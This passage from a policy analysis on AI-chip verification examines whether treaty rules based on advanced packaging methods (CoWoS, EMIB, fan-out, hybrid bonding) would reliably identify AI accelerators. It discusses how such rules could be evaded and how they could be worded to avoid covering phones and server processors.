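A threshold based on area is also easier to evade. Intel can join several base dies in one package with its silicon bridge, EMIB, a combination sold as EMIB 3.5D. A designer could replace one 1,000 mm² interposer with two of 500 mm² and stay below the threshold. To prevent this, the rule would need to count the total area of interposer silicon in the package, much as the American export rule adds up the transistors of separate dies.

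HBM is therefore the better condition. The only additional accelerators it would miss are those with a silicon interposer but no HBM, and none of the products discussed so far fits that description. A designer could build one by joining several dies full of SRAM. If that became common, negotiators could also require a declaration for any package with more than 600 mm² of interposer. That rule would again cover some switch chips, but most of those come from plants already on the list.

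The rule's serious misses come from the term "silicon interposer". CoWoS-L is now the mainstream version of CoWoS, and Wallstreetcn reports that Nvidia uses it for Blackwell and Rubin. If about 100,000 of Nvidia's 780,000 wafers in 2026 go to server processors and up to 30,000 to switches, at least 650,000 are left for GPUs, or 47 percent of estimated CoWoS demand from all customers. The rule would miss nearly all of these GPU wafers. It would also miss Google's next TPU, which uses Intel's EMIB-T.

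Existing production lines can also stop meeting a strict silicon-interposer rule. Wccftech describes a Morgan Stanley note on AMD and Broadcom giving up CoWoS-S capacity, which Nvidia could then convert to CoWoS-L. After such a conversion, a plant could drop off the list while making more powerful accelerators than before.

A definition that requires HBM already excludes all of the laptops. Also requiring a silicon interposer only excludes packages that connect HBM to a processor by other means, which in 2026 include most of Nvidia's new GPUs.

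## Do organic interposers and silicon bridges mark AI accelerators?

Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin GPUs sit on an interposer that is mostly molding compound, with small pieces of silicon set into it. Google is reportedly moving its next TPU to a package with no interposer. To cover both, a treaty would have to name organic interposers and silicon bridges as well as silicon interposers. But server processors use the same methods, and the forecasts for just two of these processors total 12.5 million units.

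### How a redistribution layer is made

TSMC makes the wiring in a silicon interposer by filling trenches with copper and polishing them flat. To make a redistribution layer, a packager instead builds copper wires up from a flat surface.

1. The packager spreads a liquid polymer, often polyimide, over the surface, opens small holes in it with light and bakes it hard. The holes lead to the connections below.
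2. It deposits a very thin film of metal over everything.
3. It adds a light-sensitive coating and opens channels in it where the wires will go.
4. It electroplates copper into the channels.
5. It strips the coating and etches away the thin film between the wires, so that they no longer touch.
6. It covers the wires with more polymer and repeats the steps for the next layer.

Engineers call this a semi-additive process. The etching in step five limits how fine the wires can be, because it also eats into their sides. Hu and colleagues describe silicon bridges wired both ways, with lines and gaps of 0.8 µm from the trench method and 2 µm from the semi-additive method.

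CoWoS-R uses a stack of these layers as the whole interposer. According to TSMC, it has been in volume production since 2023, and its flexible polymer absorbs some of the strain between the chips and the package substrate. But the wires are coarse, and TSMC runs grounded wires between the signal wires to shield them. With one grounded wire per signal wire, the 2,048 data lines of an HBM4 stack would need a strip 16 mm wide on a single layer. That is wider than the stack itself, so designers spread the lines over several layers.

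That is enough for the fastest memory. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*, a conference report for SemiAnalysis by Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026), describes a design by the chip company Marvell with 2 µm lines on nine layers. Marvell changed the die at the bottom of the HBM stack so that it needs half as many data lines, each running twice as fast. The link carries 4.1 terabytes a second, the same as 2,048 lines at 16 gigabits a second each. TSMC has also built a test package on CoWoS-R with four processor-like dies and eight HBM stacks. These examples show that a rule limited to wires finer than 1 µm could miss a powerful accelerator, though neither is on sale.

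### Why leading GPUs moved to CoWoS-L

CoWoS-L combines redistribution layers with silicon bridges. Hu and colleagues describe how TSMC builds the interposer on a temporary carrier wafer. TSMC first forms copper posts on the carrier and places tested bridges between them. It then fills the gaps with molding compound, polishes the surface and adds a redistribution layer. The processors and HBM stacks go on top, and a second redistribution layer and larger solder bumps go underneath. The bridges carry data between neighboring dies, while the copper posts give power a more direct route up from the substrate.

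This avoids the size limit of a single silicon interposer. Blackwell has two large processor dies and eight HBM stacks. If the dies are close to the reticle limit and each stack covers about 110 mm², together they take up roughly 2,500 mm². The largest CoWoS-S interposer is 2,700 mm², which leaves very little room for gaps and edges. TSMC's first CoWoS-L product went into volume production in 2024 at 3.5 reticles, just above the CoWoS-S limit.

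Small bridges also have better yields. At a defect rate that would ruin 16 percent of 3.3-reticle interposers, only 0.3 percent of 54 mm² bridges would be faulty, and TSMC could discard those before placing them. The mixed structure also withstood repeated heating and cooling. Hu and colleagues put test packages through 1,500 cycles between −40 and 125 °C without a significant change in electrical resistance.

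TSMC's 2026 figures suggest that the method works at scale. According to TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026), TSMC said that its 5.5-reticle CoWoS was in volume production, with yields consistently above 98 percent on several customers' AI products and as high as 99 percent on some. TSMC expects to pass 14 reticles by 2029. Wallstreetcn lists a 14-reticle version with 20 HBM stacks for 2028 and a larger one with 24 for 2029.

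Sources also use the term "silicon interposer" differently when describing CoWoS-L. Hu and colleagues, who work for TSMC, present CoWoS-L as a replacement for a silicon interposer, but TrendForce wrote in 2025 that it "incorporates a silicon interposer into the package". A state could therefore cite TSMC's engineers to justify leaving a CoWoS-L line off its declaration, even if an inspector cited TrendForce to object.

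### EMIB and EMIB-T

Intel's EMIB puts the bridge in the package substrate and has no interposer. The manufacturer opens a shallow cavity in the substrate where two dies will meet, fixes a bridge in it, and covers the bridge with more resin and copper. The dies then attach directly to the substrate through bumps that are closely spaced above the bridge and farther apart elsewhere. One recent Intel test package has bumps 36, 55 and 110 µm apart.

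Current can't rise through an ordinary EMIB bridge, so it has to come up through the substrate nearby and spread sideways. EMIB-T adds through-silicon vias to the bridge, which carry power straight up to the chips. Ahmad and colleagues report Intel's claim that this reduces the voltage drop by 68 to 80 percent. Intel also puts capacitors in the bridge to steady the power supply.

The change is mainly for newer HBM, which has more data lines and needs more power. Intel simulated EMIB-T with HBM4E, the next version of HBM4, at 12 gigabits a second per line, which would give each 2,048-line stack about 3.1 terabytes a second. The signal was still readable in simulations at 16 gigabits a second per line.

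In November 2025 TrendForce thought EMIB's lower bandwidth and slightly longer delays gave GPU makers a reason to stay with CoWoS, and it expected EMIB to appeal mainly to companies designing custom chips. Intel's newer results weaken that argument but don't remove it. Ahmad and colleagues still place EMIB-T behind CoWoS in several respects, including capacitance. Intel's capacitors hold 500 nanofarads per square millimeter, while Hu and colleagues reported 1,100 for TSMC's in 2023.

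### Size, yield and cost

Intel has begun making its first EMIB-T product for a customer, a package about 120 mm square that Intel describes as nine reticles in size. GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) points out that Intel adds up the area of the processor and memory silicon, while TSMC measures the interposer underneath. Intel's nine reticles and TSMC's 5.5 are therefore not directly comparable.

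Measuring the whole package gives a third number. A package 120 mm on each side covers 14,400 mm², or about 17 reticles. Granite Rapids-AP, an Intel server processor, measures 70 by 105 mm, or almost nine reticles. If a treaty set a threshold of eight reticles without specifying which area to measure, it could cover an ordinary server processor based on package area and leave out TSMC's largest accelerators based on interposer area.

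| | CoWoS-R | CoWoS-L | EMIB and EMIB-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring between dies | 2 µm lines in polymer | 0.8 µm lines in silicon bridges | Fine lines in silicon bridges |
| Size reached | 3.3-reticle interposer in a test package | 5.5-reticle interposer in production | Nine reticles of silicon in first production |
| Size planned | No separate target | More than 14 reticles by 2029 | More than 12 reticles by 2028 |
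| Yield | No separate figure | Above 98 percent | About 90 percent, by outside estimates |
| Cost | Lower than a silicon interposer | Lower than one large silicon interposer | 30 to 50 percent below CoWoS, by one estimate |

The EMIB yields are the least certain numbers in the table. Wccftech's *Intel’s EMIB Hits 90% Yield as Analyst Signals Foundry Breakthrough* quotes an analyst at GF Securities, and Wallstreetcn puts EMIB-T's yield in the final assembly stages above 90 percent. At a briefing on December 4, Intel's packaging chief, Seok-Hee Lee, said yields were ahead of the year-end target. 李 (2026), in *英特尔称已完成三大HBM厂商认证，9倍光罩封装启动生产* ("Intel says it has qualified HBM from three makers and started nine-reticle production"), notes that Intel gave no yield figure for the nine-reticle product. 권 (2026), in *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산* ("Intel validates HBM from three memory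 makers, full EMIB-T production in 2027"), reports that Lee was referring to the substrate, and a good substrate can still end up in a defective package if a die doesn't attach properly.

Yield affects the cost comparison because a failed package can waste the processor and all its memory. If EMIB costs 40 percent less than CoWoS but yields 90 percent instead of 98 percent, and every failure is a total loss, EMIB would be cheaper overall only if the processor and memory together cost less than about four times the CoWoS packaging. With equal yields, EMIB would be cheaper regardless of the cost of the processor and memory.

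The same difference in yield matters to inspectors because diverted HBM stacks would be easier to hide among more scrap. A plant that packaged 100,000 accelerators with eight stacks each would lose 16,000 stacks at 98 percent yield and 80,000 at 90 percent.

### Which accelerators are moving to EMIB

Intel already used EMIB in its own data-center GPU with HBM, Ponte Vecchio. Its use by outside customers is new, and news reports often mix those customers' announced plans with rumors.

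| Customer and chip | Method | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, unspecified Azure chips | EMIB | Announced by both companies |
| Unnamed customer, processor with HBM | EMIB-T | Confirmed by Intel, with first batches in production |
| Google's next TPU | EMIB-T | Reported |
| Google, more than 3 million TPUs in 2028 | EMIB | Reported |
| Nvidia's Feynman GPU | EMIB | Reported |
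| Meta, a server processor for 2028 | EMIB | Reported |

Microsoft's agreement is the firmest, because Intel (2026) itself announced it on November 18. Telecompaper's *Microsoft, Intel boost partnership to advance Azure infrastructure* describes the product as "Azure first-party silicon", meaning chips that Microsoft designs for its own cloud. 권 calls them AI chips, but Microsoft designs both accelerators and ordinary server processors, and GeekRadar notes that the announcement doesn't specify the chip. The confirmed order may therefore not be for an accelerator.

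The unnamed customer's chip is more clearly an accelerator. Intel showed a processor surrounded by input/output chips and HBM, with more than 20 bridges connecting them. The customer has finished the design, and Intel plans to increase production in 2027.

That timing would fit Google's next TPU, code-named Humufish, but Intel hasn't named the customer. TechNews' *Google TPU 傳放棄台積電 CoWoS 轉向英特爾 EMIB-T，以分散風險與降低成本* (2026) ("Google's TPU reportedly drops TSMC's CoWoS for Intel's EMIB-T") reports that Google has used CoWoS since its third-generation TPU, and CoWoS-L for the seventh and eighth. SemiAnalysis appears to be the main source for the reported switch. 龙's *SemiAnalysis：谷歌下一代TPU将采用英特尔EMIB-T封装* ("SemiAnalysis: Google's next TPU will use Intel's EMIB-T packaging") relays SemiAnalysis's explanation that EMIB-T costs less, wastes less silicon and gives Google a second supplier. Google can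 still fall back on CoWoS if Intel is late.

By August, *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification* (Liu, 2026) described Google's choice as confirmed. But when Microsoft signed in November, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) called Microsoft the first company to commit publicly to EMIB. If that is right, Google had not announced anything by then. The largest reported order, for Intel to package more than 3 million Google TPUs in 2028, also came without an announcement (James, 2026, *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*).

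TrendForce wrote in 2025 that Meta was considering EMIB for its MTIA accelerators, but Wccftech and Wallstreetcn both link Meta's 2028 plan to a server processor.

Negotiators shouldn't wait to learn whether the rumors are true. If Google's reported order is real, a rule that covered only CoWoS would miss 3 million accelerators in one year. Even if the order isn't real, the rule would leave out a package with HBM that Intel is already making.

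### Server processors on the same lines

Nvidia's Vera, the server processor it sells alongside its Rubin GPUs, is the largest known use of CoWoS-R, but the only source for this is an article by Wallstreetcn. The article repeats forecasts from other sources of 5.75 million Veras and, in 2027, 6.75 million of AMD's Venice server processors. ASE, SPIL and Amkor are forecast to package most of the Venice processors.

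Vera and Venice processors each use far less wafer area than an accelerator does. If both forecasts are for 2027, the two products would need about 370,000 of the 2.68 million wafers in Morgan Stanley's demand estimate, or 14 percent. But if the remaining wafers held nine to 16 packages each, Vera and Venice would make up between a quarter and nearly 40 percent of all packages, so an inspector counting packages would encounter them often.

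Intel has used EMIB in several generations of its Xeon server processors, including Sapphire Rapids and Granite Rapids. According to 권, Intel has shipped more than 150 million products that use EMIB or Foveros. Most are probably laptop processors with Foveros, since Intel had shipped nearly 100 million AI PC processors by the end of 2025, but the rest could include millions of Xeons.

According to the headline of Schilling (2026), in *Hot Chips 2026*, Intel is turning away from EMIB for its own processors while it pursues outside customers. If that includes future Xeons, accelerators will make up a larger share of EMIB's output, making EMIB a better sign of AI hardware than it is today.

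Apple reportedly uses a silicon bridge to join two large processor dies in its Ultra desktop chips. An Intel laptop processor from 2018 reportedly used EMIB, Intel's silicon bridge, to connect an AMD graphics chip to a stack of HBM. A rule covering silicon bridges would wrongly include both products, and the Intel processor would still qualify if the rule also required HBM. That processor is old, and the current price and scarcity of HBM make a successor unlikely. Negotiators should check both examples against the makers' own documents before relying on them.

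### Are server processors false positives?

Every AI data center needs server processors to prepare data, schedule work for the accelerators and run the software tools that AI agents use. Intel described these processors as central to modern AI systems when it announced a partnership with Google. Intel has a commercial interest in that description, and it said in the same announcement that Google uses Xeons for general-purpose work. AMD similarly advertises Microsoft's new servers, which use sixth-generation EPYC processors (the Venice family), for jobs from AI data systems to semiconductor design.

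Staff at a packaging plant can't tell which of these jobs a processor will do, because the same Venice chip could go into an AI data center or a bank's payment system. A treaty meant to count accelerators should treat these chips as false positives, even when they end up next to a GPU. Including them would increase the total without making it a much better measure of how much AI training a country could do.

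Vera is a partial exception because Nvidia's standard Vera Rubin systems contain one Vera for every two Rubin GPUs. If all 5.75 million Veras went into those systems, they would be paired with 11.5 million GPUs. Inspectors could compare that number with Nvidia's declared GPU production. The comparison would be approximate, since Nvidia also sells Vera for servers without GPUs, but if Nvidia declared 5 million GPUs and 5.75 million Veras, inspectors would have reason to ask Nvidia about the difference.

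The errors would also do less harm than they would with phones. Server processors, like switch chips, would add records to check at TSMC's plants but few buildings to the list. ASE, SPIL and Amkor may have lines that package only Venice, and a rule based on process would list those lines unnecessarily. Knowing about them is still somewhat useful, because a line that can join several large dies to fine wiring may need only limited changes to add HBM. An inspectorate could put them in a lighter category, with an annual visit and a duty to report any delivery of HBM.

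Requiring HBM would exclude Vera and Venice, which use ordinary memory outside the package, but it would not exclude every server processor. Intel's Xeon Max, a version of Sapphire Rapids for supercomputers, has HBM in the package, connected by EMIB. Such products are rare enough for a treaty to list them individually.

### From round wafers to square panels

Rectangular interposers fit poorly on round wafers, and the fit gets worse as the interposers grow. A 14-reticle interposer would cover about 11,600 mm². If it measured 100 by 116 mm, only three would fit on a 300 mm wafer, while six would fit on a 310 by 310 mm panel.

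TSMC's answer is CoPoS (chip on panel on substrate), which makes the interposers on a rectangular panel instead of a round wafer. *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026) calls this change "round-to-square". Wallstreetcn expected TSMC to finish setting up a pilot line in June 2026 and to start large-scale production in 2028 or 2029. One difficulty is that a large, thin panel bends as it heats and cools. Ahmad and colleagues saw severe warping in a 240 mm square package that Intel displayed, although that was an EMIB-T sample and not a TSMC panel.

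A treaty signed in 2027 could be out of date within two years if it defined a declarable line as one that places chips on a wafer, because the same plant could make the same accelerator on a panel and no longer meet the definition. A definition based on the trade name CoWoS would have the same problem.

A definition based on wafers no longer fits Intel's packaging. In EMIB, the dies go onto a substrate cut from a panel, and the packaging itself uses silicon wafers only for the bridges. If a package needed 20 bridges of 54 mm², the size of one in Intel's tests, a single wafer would supply about 60 packages, and three million TPUs would need around 50,000 wafers. The same number of 5.5-reticle silicon interposers would need about 340,000 wafers, so a reporting threshold based on wafers would count Intel's line as about a seventh of its real size.

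Defining the rule by material is no more reliable than defining it by shape. Wallstreetcn describes an EMIB package that Intel showed in early 2026 with a glass core in its substrate, which might fall outside a rule about organic substrates. Intel also plans bridges that contain working circuits, and Ahmad and colleagues report that TSMC is further along with its own. A rule about passive bridges would miss both companies' designs. Negotiators could avoid all of these gaps by covering any structure inside a package that connects a processor to HBM, whatever its material or shape, and by measuring output in finished packages.

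## Can phone fan-out packaging be left out?

Many phone processors sit on redistribution layers, the same kind of copper and polymer wiring used in an organic interposer. A treaty that covered every package with these layers would therefore cover iPhones. Negotiators might want to exempt fan-out packaging by name for this reason, but the exemption would also cover some AI processors. AMD has sold an accelerator with HBM in a fan-out package, and Tesla's Dojo processor is a fan-out package the size of a whole wafer.

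### How TSMC packages a phone processor

TSMC calls its fan-out process InFO, short for integrated fan-out. The phone version has six main steps.

1. TSMC grows copper posts on a temporary carrier wafer, leaving gaps between them for the dies.
2. It glues tested processor dies into the gaps, face up, with short copper studs on their connection pads.
3. It presses molding compound around the dies and posts, then grinds the surface until the copper shows. The result is a new wafer, made mostly of plastic.
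4. It builds redistribution layers across the dies and the surrounding compound.
5. It adds solder balls and removes the carrier.
6. A saw cuts the wafer into packages, and a separate memory package goes on top of each one, soldered to the copper posts.

In a typical example from Chip Scale Review (2022), a chip 10 mm square goes into a package 13.42 mm square, which has 80 percent more area for solder balls than the chip alone.

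InFO gives phone makers a thinner package. According to TSMC's *Integrated Fan-Out (InFO) Wafer Level Packaging*, it needs no organic substrate and no solder bumps under the die, so the whole stack is less than 1 mm tall in phones and less than 0.9 mm in wearables.

The gain in bandwidth is small compared with what an accelerator needs. Data must travel to the memory through the copper posts, and WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging* identifies their spacing as one of the limits. TSMC (2016) targeted 64 gigabytes a second when it demonstrated a link to memory inside an InFO package, while one HBM4 stack delivers 32 times as much.

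InFO is a chip-first process, meaning the dies are in place before the wiring is built. This is simple and cheap, but a fault in the wiring ruins a good die. The dies also shift slightly during molding, so the wiring may miss their pads. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Fan-Out Packaging Gets Competitive*, John Park of the design-software company Cadence says that fan-out works very well for one or two dies, but shifting becomes the limiting factor at around half a dozen. Chip Scale Review associates chip-first assembly with dies of up to 12 by 12 mm. Nvidia's V100 die has almost six times that area.

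Chip-last assembly, the order TSMC uses for CoWoS, builds the wiring first, then attaches the dies with bumps. SemiAnalysis' *The Future Of Packaging Gets Blurry* lists larger dies, larger packages and finer wires among the advantages of chip-last assembly. A treaty might therefore exempt only chip-first packages, but that exemption probably wouldn't cover Apple's newest phone processor.

### The iPhone's new package

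Until 2026, Apple stacked memory on top of its phone processors. The A20 Pro, which Apple (2026) announced in September for the iPhone 18 Pro, has its memory beside the processor. Apple moved the memory to improve cooling, since the processor can now touch the phone's vapor chamber directly.

Apple calls this "custom packaging" and doesn't name the process. Earlier supply-chain reports identified it as TSMC's wafer-level multi-chip module, or WMCM, which TrendForce (2025) described as a hybrid of InFO and CoWoS. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, quoted by 9to5Mac, said WMCM uses a molding compound that also serves as underfill, the resin that fills the gap beneath a die mounted on bumps. A chip-first package has no such gap, so if Kuo is right, the A20 Pro is probably chip-last.

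The new iPhone processor therefore resembles an accelerator on an organic interposer, with logic and memory side by side on redistribution layers. A definition of 2.5D packaging that mentioned only this arrangement would cover the phone chip too.

The memory is still very different. Apple advertises 50 percent more bandwidth than in the previous model. That matches a leak in MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Chip Leak Indicates Major GPU and Memory Bandwidth Improvements* (2026), which described ordinary LPDDR5X phone memory connected by 96 data lines instead of 64. At 9.6 gigabits a second per line, a common speed for this memory, the phone would get about 115 gigabytes a second, one eighteenth of what a single HBM4 stack delivers.

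### How many phones for each accelerator

Apple first used InFO in 2016, for the iPhone 7's A10 processor. TrendForce reported in 2024 that Google's Tensor phone chips would move to InFO the following year, which would end Apple's exclusive use of it. Samsung has its own version, made on panels, and used it to package a processor and a power chip together for a Galaxy watch, according to TechInsights' *Logic Webinar*. Semiconductor Engineering reports that radio chips, power-management chips and modems also use fan-out packaging, so a phone can contain several fan-out packages.

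Production capacity roughly indicates volume. TrendForce's *Facing CoWoS Shortage, TSMC's Taichung Plant Joins Capacity Support* (2023) put InFO output from TSMC's Longtan plant at about 100,000 units a month, presumably wafers, while analysts expected 110,000 units of CoWoS for all of 2023. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands WMCM Packaging for Apple* (2026) cites investors' estimates that the new process will reach 60,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and more than 120,000 in 2027.

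A 300 mm wafer can hold about 330 packages, each 13.42 mm square, or about 160 if the memory beside the processor doubles the package area. The table compares these counts with those for a CoWoS wafer, which holds 9 accelerators at the 5.5-reticle size and 16 at the 3.3-reticle size. Its figures are calculated as if every line ran at full capacity.

| Comparison | Fan-out packages | CoWoS packages | Fan-out packages for each CoWoS package |
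|---|---|---|---|
| InFO at Longtan and all CoWoS, 2023 | about 400 million a year | about 1.8 million a year, at 16 per wafer | about 225 |
| WMCM and CoWoS, end of 2026 | 9.6 million a month | 1.2 to 2.1 million a month | 5 to 8 |
| WMCM and CoWoS, 2027 | 19 million a month | 1.8 to 3.2 million a month | 6 to 11 |
| Half of all phones and CoWoS demand, 2026 | 500 million a year | 12 to 22 million a year | 23 to 41 |

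The last row is the best estimate for a rule that used the term "fan-out", because the two rows above it leave out older InFO products and all packaging by companies other than TSMC. The estimate assumes one fan-out package per phone. With two, the rule would cover about 45 to 80 packages for each accelerator. Some CoWoS packages contain server processors and switch chips rather than accelerators, so the true ratio is higher still.

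Phones no longer outnumber accelerators by hundreds to one, mostly because CoWoS has grown since 2023, from 110,000 wafers a year to about 1.56 million a year (130,000 a month) by AsiaAI.FYI's estimate.

### What a blanket exemption would miss

AMD's MI250X is an accelerator with HBM, and a version of it powers the American supercomputer Frontier. SemiAnalysis describes its package as two fan-out assemblies on one large substrate, each with silicon bridges between a GPU die and its memory. If a treaty exempted all fan-out, the plant that packaged the MI250X would not have to declare that work.

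According to WikiChip Fuse, TSMC designed a version of InFO to carry HBM and promoted it as a cheaper alternative to CoWoS. Amkor extended a fan-out process it first developed for phones and used it to join a processor to two HBM stacks. SPIL sells a "fan-out multi-chip module" that, according to Chip Scale Review, has a redistribution-layer interposer built before the dies are attached. That description closely matches CoWoS-R, so SPIL could claim a fan-out exemption for a package that TSMC would have to declare.

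Wafer-scale fan-out is a bigger gap. In TSMC's System-on-Wafer, the molded wafer stays whole and becomes one package with dozens of dies. According to Patel, Tesla's first Dojo processor, built for AI training, uses this method. Unlike an uncut Cerebras wafer, a System-on-Wafer package contains only dies that passed their tests. Dojo is also a reason not to treat chip-first assembly as a sign of small chips, since TSMC evidently places dozens of dies despite Park's limit of half a dozen.

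According to TrendForce (2024), the first System-on-Wafer product was mainly for logic chips, and TSMC expected to have a version based on CoWoS ready by 2027. Futurum's *Too Important to Ignore* (2025) describes the newer design, SoW-X, as holding up to 16 processor dies at the reticle limit and 80 HBM4 stacks, and forecasts its effects for around the end of the decade. Those stacks would deliver about 164 terabytes of data a second. One SoW-X would contain as many large dies as eight of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and as many memory stacks as ten.

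### Could a phone line switch to accelerators?

Even a carefully worded exemption could be risky if a plant could quickly convert a phone line to accelerators. The two lines share much of their equipment. Patel lists Tokyo Electron machines for coating and developing, Veeco lithography machines and Applied Materials copper deposition tools for InFO's wiring, and an organic interposer needs the same types of machine. Both methods also use carriers, molding presses, grinders and saws.

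Phone fan-out and accelerator packaging differ most in how they attach the dies. Deca, which licenses fan-out technology, measures where each die has landed and adjusts the wiring to match, so its placement machines need to be accurate only to 15 µm. On a CoWoS package, the wiring is made before the dies are attached, and the micro-bumps are 30 to 60 µm apart. An error of 15 µm would be a quarter to a half of that spacing, so a converted phone production line would need more precise bonding machines. It would also need underfill equipment and a way to mount large modules on substrates. It might also need better lithography, because TSMC lists wire widths and gaps of just under 10 µm for phones, while accelerators use 2 µm or less. TSMC's InFO production lines for network chips already print wires that fine.

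The closest documented conversion is for an Apple phone chip. TrendForce reported in January 2026 that TSMC was adding WMCM capacity mainly by upgrading InFO equipment at Longtan, and was also building a new line at Chiayi. The upgrade moves existing machines from chip-first fan-out toward interposer-style assembly, but TrendForce didn't report how long it takes or which machines TSMC replaces.

There is also evidence that InFO and CoWoS share buildings. According to TSMC's annual report for 2019, Longtan and another plant joined the company's original packaging site to meet demand for CoWoS. By 2023, Longtan made mostly InFO and some CoWoS, and TSMC had moved some InFO capacity to southern Taiwan. Amkor's planned site in Arizona will offer both methods, with Apple as its first major customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amkor and TSMC team up for advanced packaging in the U.S*. None of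 these reports describes a packaging line converted from phone chips to accelerators.

The WMCM lines deserve more attention than older InFO lines because they already place several dies side by side. If TSMC converted 12,000 wafers a month, a tenth of its planned 2027 WMCM capacity, it could package roughly 1.3 to 2.3 million accelerators a year. Most accelerator designs would need HBM, so memory deliveries would probably reveal the conversion. A treaty could therefore require the same reports of HBM deliveries from exempt phone lines as from server processor lines.

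### Wording the exemption

Negotiators could exempt fan-out packages that have no HBM, that are small, or that contain fewer than two large dies. The table applies each test to some of the products above, with 3,000 mm² as the area limit and 400 mm² as the minimum for a large die.

| Fan-out package | No HBM | Under 3,000 mm² | Fewer than two large dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone processor, memory on top | exempt | exempt | exempt |
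| A20 Pro, memory alongside | exempt | exempt | exempt |
| Apple M1 Ultra, a desktop processor | exempt | exempt | declared |
| AMD MI250X | declared | probably exempt | declared |
| Tesla Dojo | exempt | declared | declared |
| TSMC SoW-X | declared | declared | declared |

A test based on memory type alone would miss Dojo, because its wafer-sized package holds only logic. A test that counts large dies would catch all three AI products, but it would also catch the M1 Ultra, which joins two processor dies with a silicon bridge. The die-count test would also be easy to evade with smaller dies, since none of the eight computing dies in AMD's MI300X would count as large.

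The best exemption covers only fan-out packages that have no HBM and are smaller than 3,000 mm². This rule sorts every product in the table correctly. The area limit doesn't have to be exact, because a phone package covers a few hundred square millimeters and a wafer-scale one covers tens of thousands. But a limit near 1,000 mm² would start to exclude network chips from the exemption, since TSMC's list includes one on 1.5 reticles of fan-out, or about 1,290 mm².

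Inspectors have to measure the area of the molded part with the fine wiring. Dillinger (2020) reports in *Highlights of the TSMC Technology Symposium* that TSMC planned to test a 2.5-reticle InFO assembly, about 2,150 mm², on a package 110 mm square. The whole package covers 12,100 mm², so measuring that instead would put an exempt product far over the limit. If a package contains several fan-out assemblies, as the MI250X does, inspectors should add up their areas.

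A "no HBM" condition also needs careful wording. In 2019 TSMC showed a fan-out package that connected 16 memory chips directly to one processor, and discussed a version with two processors and 32 memory chips as an alternative to HBM. The memory chips connect through copper posts in the molding compound, so a definition of HBM based on through-silicon vias would probably not cover them. The package TSMC showed had only twice the memory bandwidth of an ordinary phone package, too little to threaten an agreement on AI. A limit of perhaps 1,000 gigabytes a second on the total bandwidth between processor and memory would leave room for phones to improve while covering a much faster successor to that package.

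Some AI chips would remain exempt. Patel expected Tesla to use Samsung's fan-out packaging for its HW 4.0 car computer, but that computer runs driving software and matters little for a treaty about data centers. An accelerator that kept all its data in on-die memory could also stay below 3,000 mm², so inspectors would have to find it at the fab.

For wafer-scale products, a plant should report how many processor dies and HBM stacks it used as well as how many packages it finished. Otherwise an order of 10,000 SoW-X units would look small, although it would contain as many large processor dies as 80,000 Blackwell GPUs.

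## Does hybrid bonding mark AI accelerators?

In 2026, hybrid bonding is far more common in phone cameras and solid-state drives than in AI accelerators, even though it joins silicon more densely than any other packaging method and requires expensive equipment. AMD uses it in its accelerators, but Nvidia's orders for it reportedly won't become large until 2027. It could matter more for identifying accelerators later, because chip designers want to use it to put memory directly on top of a processor. Such a chip might have no HBM beside it, and HBM has so far been the best sign of an accelerator.

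### Polishing, contact and heat

Each of the two surfaces in a hybrid bond is a thin layer of glass (silicon dioxide) with copper pads set into it. The packager first polishes both surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat. Chip Scale Review (2023) puts the typical roughness of the glass below 0.4 nm, about the width of two atoms.

Polishing removes copper and glass at different rates, which leaves each pad slightly hollow. 3D InCites' *IME* explains that the depth of these hollows has to stay within a narrow range. Pads that stick out can force the wafers apart, while hollows that are too deep leave gaps in the finished joint. The range is narrow because the copper has to fill the hollow by expanding. Copper grows by about 17 parts per million per degree, so a pad 1 µm deep becomes only about 3.4 nm taller when the packager heats it by 200 degrees. (In practice it rises somewhat more,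 because the surrounding glass stops it from spreading sideways.)

The packager then cleans both surfaces and treats them with plasma, which prepares the glass to stick. A machine lines up the pads and brings the surfaces together at room temperature, and the glass bonds on contact. *The Quest for 3D Hybrid Bonding* (Vardaman, 2025) lists a required alignment accuracy of better than 0.3 µm, compared with 3 to 10 µm for micro-bumps. Finally, the packager heats the bonded parts, to more than 200 °C at SK hynix, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The copper pads expand, touch and join, which leaves no gap to fill with resin.

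A speck of dust can hold the surfaces apart, so hybrid bonding needs cleaner rooms than ordinary packaging. Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Hybrid Bonding Better* describes cutting dies with plasma, which produces less debris than a blade or laser.

Manufacturers can bond whole wafers or separate dies. In wafer-to-wafer bonding, the manufacturer aligns two wafers once, bonds them, and then saws them into pairs of dies. This allows the finest spacing, but the dies on both wafers must be the same size, and a good die may be bonded to a faulty one. If 90 percent of the dies on each wafer work, only 81 percent of the pairs will. In die-to-wafer bonding, the packager tests the dies first and places only good ones, which can be smaller than the dies beneath them, but must align each die separately. A roadmap from the Belgian research institute imec, which Vardaman reproduces, puts die-to-wafer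 bonding at a spacing of about 10 µm today and wafer-to-wafer bonding at 2 µm, moving toward 0.4 µm.

On a square grid, the number of connections depends only on the spacing:

connections per mm² = (1,000 ÷ spacing in µm)²

Micro-bumps are typically spaced 40 µm apart, which gives 625 connections per square millimeter. A spacing of 9 µm gives about 12,300, or about 20 times as many. Vardaman reports a spacing of roughly 9 µm for AMD's first stacked cache, while Patel reported 17 µm. This disagreement is a reason to avoid a treaty threshold of, say, 10 µm, because AMD's processors could fall on either side of it depending on whose measurement the inspectors accepted.

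### Cameras, drives and computers

Sony, TSMC and Samsung all make camera sensors with wafer-to-wafer bonding. Even if only half of the about one billion phones sold in 2026 contained just one of these sensors each, that would be 500 million sensors, compared with 12 to 22 million packages from all estimated CoWoS demand that year.

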